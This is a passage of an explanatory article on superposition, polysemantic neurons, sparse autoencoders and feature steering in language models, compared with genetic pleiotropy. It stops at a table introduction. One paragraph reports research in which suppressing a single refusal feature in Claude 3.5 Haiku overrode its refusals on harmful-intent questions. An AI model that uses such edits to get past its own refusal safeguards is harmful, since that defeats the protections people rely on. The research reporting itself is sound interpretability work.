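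*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with colours. It represents red, green and blue as three arrows in a plane, 120° apart. A dark red made of one third of full red lands on the same point as a salmon pink made of full red and two thirds each of green and blue, so the two are indistinguishable. If at most two of red, green and blue are ever active, each point corresponds to only one combination.

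To calculate the limit in general, they kept the toy model's formula but made each feature either on or off, and asked when the output shows exactly which features are on. Suppose that *k* features are on and each overlaps with some inactive feature by about 1/√*d*. If all the overlaps are positive, they add up to *k*/√*d*, which is as large as a real signal once *k* is about √*d*. If positive and negative overlaps are mixed at random, they largely cancel, and the total is only about √(*k*/*d*). But no inactive feature can appear to be on, and the largest total among up to *n* of them is greater by a factor of roughly √(log *n*). This rough argument therefore puts the limit at around *d*/log *n* active features.

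Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved both limits for suitable sets of arrows. Recovery works for almost all random combinations of up to about *d*/log *n* features, but it is guaranteed for every combination only up to about √*d* features, and somewhat fewer if the arrows point in random directions. For 1,000 neurons and 10,000 features, the formulas give about 110 and 32, but they leave out constant factors, so these numbers only indicate scale. Quadrupling the neurons for the same features would quadruple the typical limit but only double the guaranteed one.

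Because of this gap, a network could handle nearly all ordinary inputs and still fail on a combination chosen to make the interference add up. Elhage and colleagues report preliminary evidence that superposition contributes to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to mislead a network. The theorems describe arrows a mathematician has chosen, so they show what is possible, not what training produces.

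### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage of room

A neuron can respond to several features even if the network has as many neurons as features. The furry and metallic arrows described earlier are at right angles, so they do not interfere, yet neuron 1 responds to both features. This is polysemanticity without superposition. Rotating the axes can give each feature its own axis, which is impossible when there are more features than neurons.

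Elhage and colleagues explain why features line up with neurons in some layers and not in others. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which gives a network some incentive to put one feature on one neuron. Parts of a network without such a step have no preferred axes. For example, training could rotate all of a language model's word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words) and undo the rotation in the next set of weights, and the network would behave identically. It is therefore usually pointless to ask what a single coordinate of an embedding means.

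Chance can also cause one neuron to represent several features, which Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call incidental polysemanticity. A network begins with random weights, so each feature happens to affect some neuron slightly more than the others. If training penalises activity spread over many neurons, this difference grows until that neuron alone represents the feature. Two unrelated features sometimes start out affecting the same neuron most, and that neuron can end up representing both.

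The expected number of polysemantic neurons follows from counting pairs of features. With *n* features and *m* neurons, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair shares a leading neuron with probability 1/*m*. In half of these cases the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and the neuron keeps only the one with the larger weight. In the other half the signs are opposite, as with the cat and the car, so the features don't interfere and the neuron keeps both. This gives about *n*²/(4*m*) polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a network of 256 neurons and 4 in a network of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained toy networks across this range, and the counts fitted the formula fairly well.

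A network with 10,000 features would need about 25 million neurons for the expected number of such collisions to fall below one. But the toy networks saw only one feature at a time during training, so sharing never increased their loss. In the worked case, sharing adds *p*²/3 to the loss, which a network with a spare neuron could avoid by separating the features. Most unrelated features rarely occur together, so the pressure to separate them may be weak, but its strength in a large language model is unknown.

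A neuron may also seem to mix concepts only because the researcher does not know the single concept that connects them. Ivanitskiy and colleagues mention a neuron in a human brain that responded to pictures of both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow. It looks polysemantic to anyone who does not know that both acted in the sitcom *Friends*.

### Evidence from trained networks

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) tried to measure polysemanticity in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. For each channel (a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image), they collected the 50 image patches that activated it most and sorted them into two to five groups. Their index multiplies scores for how distinct the groups are, how well they match the image labels, and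 how clearly a separate model can name each group. Channels in the last block of layers scored much higher than those in the block before it. Pasting a patch from one of a neuron's groups into an image raised the neuron's activation more than pasting in an unrelated patch.

Gupta and Kumar compare the index's score for distinct groups with scores from randomly rotated copies of the same data, but rotation leaves all the distances between points unchanged, so this comparison can reveal very little. The score also rises for groups that are distinct but related, such as dog faces and dog legs.

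*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) examined GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. For each class in a dataset, it selected the 30% of neurons with the highest activations. The sets for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%, about twice the overlap expected by chance. Many of the shared neurons may respond to writing about films, though, since both classes consist of film reviews.

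The two networks also seem to differ in where features share neurons. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) summarises experiments by Gurnee and others, who found that the early layers of language models hold many features in superposition, while the middle layers have dedicated neurons for some high-level features. In ResNet-50, the later layers were more polysemantic. These results need not conflict, because both the networks and the measures differ.

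None of this shows that a network stores more features than it has neurons, because rotated axes or chance collisions would also produce mixed neurons. Ashour's abstract for a 2026 physics talk, *The Inevitable Catastrophe of Neuronal Polysemanticity*, still describes superposition as the hypothesised cause of polysemantic neurons. Superposition is the leading explanation, and large language models have so many things to represent that it would be surprising if they made no use of it.

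Several of the more specific findings come only from toy models. These include the abrupt switch between dropping and sharing a feature, the pentagons, the formula for chance collisions, and the link between correlated features and constructive interference. Elhage and colleagues say that some of the geometry seems "too elegant to be true" and may be peculiar to their model. They also trained a toy network to compute the absolute values of features held in superposition, rather than only store them. How far this result extends is disputed. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that another toy model, which seemed to compute in superposition, probably does not.

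### Pulling the features apart again

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to understand. It turns each activation vector *a* into a much longer list of numbers *f*, called latents, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

*f* = ReLU(*W*(enc) *a* + *b*(enc))

*â* = *W*(dec) *f* + *b*(dec)

Each latent has its own arrow, a column of *W*(dec), and the rebuilt vector *â* is the sum of the arrows of the active latents, apart from the bias. In the standard version, training minimises

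loss = |*a* − *â*|² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

where the arrows have length 1 and λ sets the strength of the penalty on activity. The penalty is what makes the autoencoder look for features. Take the activation vector (3, 4) from the furry example. Latents that copied the two neurons would need activations of 3 and 4, a total of 7. One latent with the furry arrow (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds the same vector with an activation of 5. The single latent has the lower penalty, so if such vectors are common, training tends to find the furry arrow.

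Anthropic's interpretability team published an influential early use of the method, *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), on its website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The team applied sparse autoencoders to a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and extracted many features that people could interpret. Zhao and colleagues report that the layer studied had 512 neurons, that the autoencoders were trained on 8 billion activation vectors, and that larger autoencoders made finer distinctions. One latent responded to Hebrew text and another to base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. The Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet also came from a sparse autoencoder, and researchers have since tied other latents to particular behaviours.

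### Where sparse autoencoders go wrong

The penalty that makes an autoencoder find features also makes their activations too low. If the furry latent has activation *f*, the loss on the vector (3, 4) is (5 − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is lowest at *f* = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the activation is 4.5 instead of 5. Newer designs change the penalty or the activation rule to reduce this error.

Sparse autoencoders can also merge features that often occur together. Suppose two features point in perpendicular directions and both have the value 1. Representing them with separate latents takes a total activation of 2, but a single latent pointing halfway between them can rebuild the same vector with an activation of 1.41. Training that penalizes total activation therefore favors a latent for the combination. That latent is polysemantic, like the units the autoencoder was meant to eliminate.

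*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues from a mathematical model of the data that features get merged because of how often they occur together, not how strongly they are correlated. Two independent features that are each active half the time have zero correlation, but they occur together on a quarter of inputs, so merging them would greatly reduce activity. Two features that always appear together, but only once in 10,000 inputs, are perfectly correlated, yet merging them would save very little.

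The same model covers two failures that researchers had explained separately. In splitting, the autoencoder divides one feature among several narrower latents. In hedging, a latent for one feature absorbs part of another. Earlier accounts associated splitting with very large autoencoders, but *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* concludes that both failures can occur in small ones. This result depends on assumptions about how the data arise, which earlier toy models made implicitly.

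A larger dictionary does not always help separate features. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) counted the latents that responded to both meanings of a word. In an autoencoder with about 32,000 latents, these made up 18% to 32% of the active latents, depending on the layer. With about 128,000 latents, the share was 22% to 33%, higher than in the smaller autoencoder at four of the five layers measured and lower only at the deepest. A latent that responds to both meanings of "bank" may represent the word itself rather than two features that the autoencoder failed to separate. Measures of superposition that do not allow for this will overestimate how much unrelated material shares a latent.

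An autoencoder's weights can also be misleading about the original network. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained 100 toy networks, each with 20 features and 5 neurons, and tested measures of how many features each neuron holds. A measure based on the overall size of the weights worked almost perfectly on the toy networks' own weights. On the weights of autoencoders trained on those networks, it gave values from 0.1 to 0.7 when the correct values ran from 1 to 4, because the sparsity penalty changes the weights so much.

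### Interference between weights

Even a perfect list of features would leave the connections between them hard to read. Researchers can calculate how strongly a feature in one layer affects a feature in a later layer, called a virtual weight, by following the first feature's direction through the weights in between. Because the features share a small number of dimensions, their virtual weights also overlap, and some, called interference weights, connect unrelated features.

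*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) demonstrates this with a toy network that passes 100 features through 20 dimensions. The network has 2,000 weights in *W*, but *W*ᵀ*W* contains 100 × 100 = 10,000 virtual weights. Only 100 of these carry a feature to its own output. The other 9,900 are interference weights, which come from overlap between the directions that represent the features. In a second network trained from a different random start, the 100 useful weights were similar to those in the first, but the interference weights were not.

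In a second toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and more complicated connections between features, some interference weights were as large as useful ones, so ignoring the small weights would not remove the interference. The researchers published this work as an informal note and asked readers to place low confidence in it. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) has since reproduced the more complicated network. It ranked the virtual weights with several methods and set all but the highest-ranked to zero. With the best method, the trimmed network had a lower loss than the complete one, as one would expect if some of the deleted weights were harmful.

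Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on real text. The model had 2.9 million weights and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its neurons with the latents of a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input. The full set of connections among tokens, positions and latents contained about 331 million virtual weights.

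One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model processes in pieces. After "IN", the correct next token is "E". But the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can therefore only make predictions worse. It does little damage, because other paths in the model almost always outweigh it. There was little pressure during training to remove it, since the few dimensions that produce it also carry useful connections.

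Turner and colleagues then measured how much each weight changes the model's predictions and how much it changes the loss. Nearly all the weights with the largest effect on predictions lowered the loss. Those with moderate effects were a mix of helpful and harmful weights. Deleting the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a loss of about 3.3 at the end of training. Deleting 85% raised it by 0.07.

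This still leaves far too many connections for anyone to read. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% lowered the loss on average, although many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the virtual weights, about 8 million, provide 90% of the total benefit. That is nearly three times as many weights as the original model has, and reaching 99% would take about 45 million. They doubt that a better ranking of the weights would help much and expect better features to help more, since several of the transcoder's latents were still polysemantic.

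## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

In his 2021 blog post *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, Chris Olah, whose group described the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1, paired pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, with polysemanticity, and treated neurons as the counterpart of genes. His three-sentence entry on the pair defines both terms and adds that one field might hold lessons for the other. Olah labelled the post a rough note, called most of its analogies very speculative, and warned that he might not stand by them after more thought.

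Elsewhere in the same post he compares genes to features rather than neurons, because training keeps features that lower the loss much as selection keeps genes that raise fitness. In this comparison, a gene with two jobs resembles one feature that several parts of the network use, whereas if genes are like neurons, it resembles a neuron that responds to two unrelated things.

### Polysemantic neurons and reused features

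In the cat-and-car neuron, two unrelated features share one unit, and neither helps the other. A part of the network that needs to detect cats would work slightly better if the neuron ignored cars. The arrangement lasts because it saves space, or because it arose by accident and training put little pressure on the network to undo it.

In feature reuse, several later parts of a network use one feature with one meaning. For example, one part of a language model might use the furry direction described earlier to predict the word "soft", while another uses it to choose between "paw" and "hand". Both need the same information, so computing it twice would waste space. The direction may still be spread across many polysemantic neurons, so a network can have both kinds of sharing at once.

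A lens enzyme is more like a reused feature than like a neuron that changes to respond to cars as well as cats. The lens could start using the enzyme without any change to the protein, much as another part of a network can start using an existing feature without changing it.

Geneticists have divided pleiotropy more finely, and their categories show where this match is weak. Hodgkin (1998), in *Seven types of pleiotropy*, gives crystallins as the best example of "adoptive" pleiotropy, in which one gene product serves quite different chemical purposes in different tissues. In "parsimonious" pleiotropy, the product does the same chemical job in several processes. For example, the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has many genes for the alpha part of its G proteins, which relay signals inside cells, but apparently only one for the beta part, which does the same thing each time. Zhang (2023), in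 *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy*, similarly separates several molecular functions from several consequences of one function. His example of the second is the yeast gene HIS7, whose enzyme uses a single catalytic activity in making both histidine and purines.

Most feature reuse probably resembles HIS7, since each reader uses the feature for the same information. The duck's heart uses lactate dehydrogenase to catalyze a reaction, while the lens uses it for its bulk. The lens enzyme is therefore a good model of how an existing part gains a new user, but a poorer model of what the part is then used for.

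Another of Hodgkin's categories has a counterpart in networks. The worm protein UNC-86, which controls gene expression, is present in 57 of the animal's 302 nerve cells, and its effect depends on which other proteins are in the cell. A feature's effect can likewise depend on which other features are active. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) examines how consistent the effects of one intervention on a feature are across contexts, and cites earlier studies in which steering sometimes pushed the output in the opposite of the intended direction.

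### Four correspondences

The table sets out the most natural pairings between shared proteins and shared features. None of them holds completely.

| Proteins | Networks | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Two jobs in separate tissues | Two features in one neuron that are rarely active together | Tissues are always separate; features sometimes coincide |
| Higher expression in one tissue | Stronger or more frequent activation | A stronger activation reaches every reader |
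| Adaptive conflict | Interference | Conflict concerns changes to the shared part; interference is an error in using it |
| Gene duplication | A feature that splits in a larger model | Gradient descent makes no copies |

Sharing does little harm in either system because the two uses rarely or never coincide. The enzyme's work in a duck's heart cannot disturb the clarity of its lens, because no cell belongs to both organs. Cat and car features that share a neuron interfere with each other only when an image contains both, and in the toy model this interference did little harm when features seldom occurred together. Tissues are the more reliable barrier, since an unusual image can always activate both features.

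With either kind of separation, a change made for one job can still affect the other. A mutation alters the enzyme in both organs, and when training adjusts a neuron's weight after a picture of a cat, the neuron's response to cars also changes.

Genes also seem to become active in more tissues as they age. According to *Beyond Mendel*, only the most recently evolved mouse genes tend to be active in a single tissue, and they soon become active in others. If features behaved similarly, those that form early in pretraining would end up with the most readers. So far this is only a guess from the analogy, but researchers could check it by counting readers in copies of a network saved at different stages of training.

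Raised expression and stronger activation both mean more of something, but they have different effects. Suppose the furry feature has an activation of 5 and a reader multiplies it by a weight of 0.2, so the reader receives 1. To give that reader ten times as much, training could raise the activation to 50, but this would also multiply what every other reader receives from the feature by ten. Training could instead raise that one reader's weight to 2, without changing what the other readers receive.

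The second change is more like a promoter mutation that raises expression in one tissue. Zhang describes a long-standing argument that animal shapes evolve more through such regulatory changes than through protein changes, because regulatory changes are thought to affect fewer traits. By the same reasoning, training should often add a use for a feature by changing only the reader.

More frequent activation is also a poor match. A gene that becomes active in a new tissue still makes the same protein, but a feature for fur that starts activating for velvet sofas as well has partly changed its meaning.

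### Conflict over a shared weight

Interference is an error in the output for a particular input, whereas adaptive conflict is an obstacle to improvement. The two often occur together. In the cat-and-car network, shortening the car's arrow would make cats easier to read and cars harder. But a reused feature can be in conflict without any interference, if turning its direction one way would help one reader and turning it the other way would help another.

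The effect of a conflict on training follows from the rule for gradient descent. Suppose that the same weights affect two losses, *A* and *B*, one for each job. Let *g*(A) be the list of slopes that gives how fast *A* rises as each weight rises, and *g*(B) the same for *B*. Training on both jobs lowers *A* + *B*, so one step moves the weights by

Δ*w* = −η(*g*(A) + *g*(B))

For a small step, the change in *A* is each weight's slope times its movement, added over all the weights. This sum is the dot product of *g*(A) and Δ*w*:

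Δ*A* ≈ *g*(A) · Δ*w* = −η(|*g*(A)|² + *g*(A) · *g*(B))

and in the same way

Δ*B* ≈ −η(|*g*(B)|² + *g*(A) · *g*(B))

The squared term is the improvement each job would get from its own gradient, and the dot product is the effect of the other job. The jobs help each other if the dot product is positive, do not affect each other if it is zero, and conflict if it is negative. *A* becomes worse when *g*(A) · *g*(B) is below −|*g*(A)|².

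Take *g*(A) = (1, 0) and *g*(B) = (−2, 1). Then |*g*(A)|² = 1, |*g*(B)|² = 5 and *g*(A) · *g*(B) = −2, so

Δ*A* ≈ −η(1 − 2) = +η

Δ*B* ≈ −η(5 − 2) = −3η

The step raises the loss on job A by η and lowers the loss on job B by 3η. The total loss falls by 2η, so training takes the step. Likewise, a mutation in the duck's gene could spread if it helped the lens more than it harmed the heart.

Training settles when *g*(A) + *g*(B) = 0. The two gradients need not be zero at that point, since equal and opposite ones also cancel. Suppose that a single weight *w* serves both jobs, that job A works best at *w* = 1 and arises on 90% of inputs, and that job B works best at *w* = −1 and arises on the other 10%. The average loss is then

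*L* = 0.9(*w* − 1)² + 0.1(*w* + 1)²

which is lowest at *w* = 0.8. The squared error is 0.04 on job A's inputs and 3.24 on job B's, which is 81 times as much. The rarer job bears most of the cost of sharing. With a separate weight for each job, both errors could be zero.

### Copies and splits

In an animal, a chance gene duplication can end such a compromise by giving each job its own gene. For this reason, Hodgkin expected adoptive pleiotropy to be short-lived on an evolutionary timescale, although he noted that it can last for significant periods, as it has in epsilon-crystallin.

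Olah considered gene duplication as an analogy for a pattern he had noticed in image classifiers. Every vision network he had studied contained detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse texture. In some of the largest networks, these seemed to split into narrower types, such as separate detectors for medium-to-low and high-to-medium boundaries. He liked the comparison because a duplicated gene can change while the original keeps working, but he also thought it weak because duplication is a separate event, whereas the split features emerge from optimisation alone.

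The match has two further problems. Researchers usually train a larger network from new random weights, so its narrow detectors can't have descended from a general detector in a smaller network. Two neurons with identical incoming and outgoing weights also receive identical gradients, so they stay identical unless something else, such as random noise in training, makes them differ. Gene copies diverge because each copy mutates independently.

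A larger network may still reach a similar result in another way. Because it has more weights, it can develop a separate feature during training for each of two jobs that would have shared one in a smaller network. This could explain the split detectors, but only if different later parts of the network use the narrow features and the general feature was a compromise between the narrow ones. Olah's observation doesn't establish either point.

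Since 2021, most reports of splitting have come from sparse autoencoders of increasing size. These reports are harder to interpret because the autoencoder grows while the network under study stays the same. The clearest warning in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), is an experiment with artificial data from two clusters in 100 dimensions. The correct answer was two features, yet a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents scored better on the autoencoder's training objective than the best dictionary of two.

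The survey also describes an autoencoder that spread a simple either-or property in GPT-2 small, the position of a name in a sentence, over at least ten latents. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these latents have distinct roles in the model. Until someone shows this, such latents are better regarded as products of the measuring method than as specialised copies.

### What a lens uses and what a reader uses

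Many different proteins can serve in a lens because almost all soluble proteins refract light about equally well. A reader in a neural network has much less choice of feature. If a reader switched from the furry direction to the metallic one, its reading for the point (3, 4) would fall from 5 to 0, and it would respond to saucepans instead of cats.

The lens is therefore a poor guide to which feature a network will reuse. A new reader depends on what the feature means, so it also inherits the feature's mistakes. If velvet cushions activate the furry direction, every reader of that direction will sometimes treat a cushion as an animal.

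Aconitase is a better match in this respect, because its regulatory job uses information the protein carries about the cell's iron supply, much as a reader uses information a feature carries about the input.

Another difference is in what preserves the original function. Ducks need a working heart in every generation, so selection keeps removing variants of lactate dehydrogenase that would fail there, however well they suit the lens. Pretraining preserves a feature's old uses in a similar way, because they keep helping to predict the text. But fine-tuning data may omit an old use entirely, and then errors on that use no longer influence the weights.

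The gradient example shows how much this matters. If training includes only job B, one step moves the weights by −η*g*(B), and the changes become

Δ*A* ≈ −η *g*(A) · *g*(B) = +2η

Δ*B* ≈ −η|*g*(B)|² = −5η

Job A now worsens twice as fast as before, and no opposing gradient limits the damage. In the one-weight example, training on job B alone would move *w* from 0.8 to −1 and raise the squared error on job A's inputs from 0.04 to 4. If the dot product were positive, training on job B would also improve job A, so leaving out an old use does not always harm it. *SteeringSafety* (2025) cites studies in which further training on data unrelated to safety made models less fair and less likely to avoid toxic language.

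Animals can also lose an unused function, as some cave fish have lost their eyes, but this usually takes many generations. In a neural network, the first step of fine-tuning can damage an existing function.

### Editing a shared feature

Mutations in the gene for alpha-B-crystallin can damage both the lens and muscle. If network features are shared in a similar way, changing one feature should affect more than one behaviour. Researchers can test this by steering, or by ablation, which removes a feature's contribution.

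Side effects could arise in several ways, and the furry direction illustrates two of them. Adding two units of it to an activation vector adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Every component that reads furriness receives two more units, so feature reuse makes all the behaviours that depend on furriness change together. The reading for "wet", whose arrow points right, also rises by 1.2 because the two features overlap, even though nothing about water has changed. The metallic reading does not change, because its arrow is at right angles to the furry one.

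A side effect can also pass along a chain. Zhang calls this vertical pleiotropy and gives the example of sickle cell disease, in which altered haemoglobin deforms red blood cells, which then block small blood vessels. In a network, only one component might use the edited feature directly, but that component's output could affect several behaviours.

#### Early results

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the side effects of steering 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet at strengths from −20 to 20. The features related to social bias and political views, and the model took two tests of knowledge as well as tests of bias and opinion. Between −5 and 5, steering did little damage to the model's general knowledge. Beyond that range its accuracy fell sharply, and the safe range was the same for every feature.

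Within the safe range, many effects were still hard to predict. As the strength of a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias rose from −5 to 5, the model's gender bias score rose by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, although the feature does not necessarily respond to text about age. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration.

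The abortion result is consistent with feature reuse, but the feature may instead represent a broader political outlook than its label suggests. People who oppose abortion and people who want less immigration often write from the same political position, so one feature covering both would help a model predict text. In that case, the effect on immigration would not be off-target. Anthropic also found that instructions in the prompt had side effects comparable to those of steering, which suggests that some of steering's side effects reflect associations the model would express anyway.

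The study could not show how many behaviours a typical feature affects, because it covered 29 features out of millions and used five evaluations. Zhang describes the same difficulty in genetics, where researchers can measure only a small fraction of an organism's traits and may miss effects smaller than their measurement error.

#### How far a change spreads

The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher proposed a model in 1930 in which every mutation affects every trait. He pictured an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait, and a mutation as a move to another point. A move in a random direction almost always changes every trait at least slightly. Zhang reports that measurements instead show most genes affecting few traits.

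Fisher's picture fits overlapping features quite well, since a push in almost any direction changes many readings a little. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, expresses the idea as a formula. If steering adds α times a direction *d*, the change in a later feature *j* is approximately

Δ*u*ⱼ ≈ α *s*ⱼ · *d*

where *s*ⱼ is the list of slopes showing how feature *j* responds to small changes in each activation. Side effects are therefore widespread when many later features are sensitive to the steered direction. This is the same kind of dot product as *g*(A) · *g*(B), with activations taking the place of weights.

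Duan steered 300 features in each of four models, from Pythia-70M (about 70 million weights) to Llama-3.1-8B (about 8 billion). He counted the features in a later layer that changed by more than a set amount, and measured whether the effect on the model's output was consistent across contexts. In GPT-2 small, steering features whose directions lay close to those of many others tended to change more of the later features, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.47.

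In Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B, the best single predictor of changes in later features was the size of the feature's direct effect on next-token scores, not crowding. Overlap explains some of the side effects, but a feature with a strong direct effect can also cause many.

The consistency scores also differed greatly between models. A score of 1 means that steering a feature always shifted the output along the same line. The groups of features that Duan tested on new text averaged about 0.8 to 0.9 in Pythia-70M, 0.5 to 0.6 in GPT-2 small and only about 0.2 in the two larger models. The same feature can evidently have different effects in different contexts, as UNC-86 does in different nerve cells. The comparison between models is less certain, because Duan also used different kinds of autoencoder and different layers.

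He then used the predictors to choose features that should steer cleanly. In Llama-3.1-8B, these features changed about a quarter fewer later features, relative to the size of their effect, than those he expected to steer badly, but their effects were not significantly more consistent.

#### Strong edits and missing effects

Some damage comes from the size of an edit, so it is weak evidence of sharing. Shi and colleagues describe tests that suppressed autoencoder latents in image generators to erase a concept. Depending on the autoencoder, between 44.7% and 100% of the altered activations fell outside the normal range. A model judging the resulting pictures found visible faults in 43% to 61% of them, compared with 1% to 2% of ordinary pictures.

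Cells often tolerate a large excess of an enzyme, but the components that read a network's activations have no similar protection from a very large one. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), suppressing any one of three features about the philosophy of mind at a high strength spoiled the model's answer to an unrelated prompt about an engine. Because all three had this effect, the damage is weak evidence of what any one of them means.

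Ablation can also have too little effect. In a preliminary check, *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that removing a single feature rarely changed a behaviour already known to depend on it. This is probably because an autoencoder often divides one representation among several latents, so the remaining latents still carry it. Geneticists have the same problem when a related gene compensates for a deleted one, as IRP2 does for IRP1 in mice.

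Shi and colleagues report a clear case in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. One latent responds to words beginning with S but not to "short". A separate latent for "short" carries the information about its first letter. Removing that latent lowered the score for the correct letter, relative to the others, by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Someone who removed only the S latent would wrongly conclude that the model did not use the first letter of "short". The latent for "short" also has two uses, since it represents both the word and its spelling.

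Single edits can still have large and useful effects. In a 2025 experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 48.1% when researchers added harmful intent to the questions, then rose to 93% when they suppressed one refusal feature. The feature evidently affects answers to many questions, as a reused feature would. The researchers did not report a broad test of what else changed.

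Overlapping features can also be less effective together than one alone. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) used a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that covers two models and separates their shared features from those found in only one. Steering a single feature found in only one model raised correct use of software tools by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. Steering shared features as well gave a smaller gain, probably because their directions overlapped and partly cancelled each other.

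Researchers need several kinds of test to tell a clean edit from a damaging one. Goyal and Daumé ask separately whether steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, whether it preserves behaviours closely related to the target, and whether those related behaviours survive when the inputs change. Feature reuse is most likely to show up in the related behaviours, which the usual tests of general knowledge largely miss. Goyal and Daumé note that such evaluations remain limited.

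Fine-tuning can also change what an edit does. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compared the effects of steering against social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, but it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning may have led other parts of the model to use the steered direction, so that the same edit affected other behaviours. It may instead have moved the feature to a different direction, so that the edit missed it. Researchers could test this by finding the feature's direction again in the fine-tuned model and repeating the edit. If unrelated outputs still fell, the first explanation would be the better one.

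## Evidence that fine-tuning gives existing features new uses

Birds' lenses recruited lactate dehydrogenase while the heart went on using it. To show that fine-tuning has recruited a feature in the same sense, an experiment must establish four things:

1. The feature existed before fine-tuning, so researchers can find it in the original model's activations.
2. The feature causes the new behaviour. Strengthening it should produce the behaviour, weakening it should reduce the behaviour, and a random change of the same size should do neither.
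3. The feature still serves its old use. If it doesn't, fine-tuning has converted the feature, much as evolution turned the scallop's aldehyde dehydrogenase into a lens protein that no longer works as an enzyme.
4. The result does not come from the measuring method. For example, a sparse autoencoder trained only on the original model can describe a fine-tuned model only in terms of the original model's features.

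Few experiments have checked whether a feature keeps its old use after fine-tuning. Suppose a feature helps a model predict some kind of ordinary text. Researchers could remove the feature from both the original and fine-tuned models and measure how much the loss on that text rises in each. If the loss rises by 0.10 in the original and 0.09 in the fine-tuned model, the feature has kept its old use. If it rises by only 0.01 in the fine-tuned model, the feature has mostly lost that use, or another feature has taken it over.

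### A direction that makes a reasoning model backtrack

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. They often backtrack, abandoning one line of working to try another, typically with a word such as "Wait". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of this behaviour in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning text from a larger model.

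They collected 300 answers from the reasoning model and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, mark where it backtracked. Then they ran both models over the same answers, recorded the activations at layer 10 of 32, and calculated a direction for each model:

*v* = (average activation shortly before backtracking) − (average activation at all comparable positions)

The vector *v* is the first average minus the second, so averages of (2, 5) and (2, 3) would give (0, 2). Measuring worked best 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually at the start of the previous sentence. The base model only processes the answers in this procedure, so the direction computed from it cannot contain anything that fine-tuning added.

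Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model's activations reliably made the reasoning model backtrack more, about as much as adding its own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues measured backtracking as the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", and their main text shows the size of the effect only in graphs. The cosine between the two directions was about 0.74, an angle of 42°. Two random directions in the model's 4,096-dimensional activation space would typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016.

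The controls, which all had weaker effects, were the average activation, random noise, a scaled copy of each activation, and directions calculated from two other kinds of sentence, deductions and problem set-ups. Noise still raised the rate of "wait" noticeably, so some backtracking may be a general response to disturbance. The direction did not work simply by raising the scores of "wait" and "but". Directions from later layers did raise those scores, but were less effective for steering.

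This is good evidence that the direction existed before fine-tuning and that strengthening it can cause backtracking. It is weaker evidence that the direction normally causes backtracking. In unsteered answers, the direction was active almost everywhere, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Small amounts of steering had little effect. Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction is one of several triggers. They studied a single reasoning model and did not test whether the direction kept its old use, which they could not identify.

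### Confidence as a possible old use

One possible old use is to represent the model's confidence in what it has written. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied three reasoning models with 32 billion weights each. Whenever a model proposed an answer in its working, they added a sentence asking it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They took the difference between the average activations for high and low ratings as a confidence direction. They calculated a second direction, for commitment, from the difference between activations for final proposals and for those the model later reconsidered.

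The table shows the gap between steering up and steering down for the best version of each direction. Backtracking here means the next token is a word such as "Wait" or "But".

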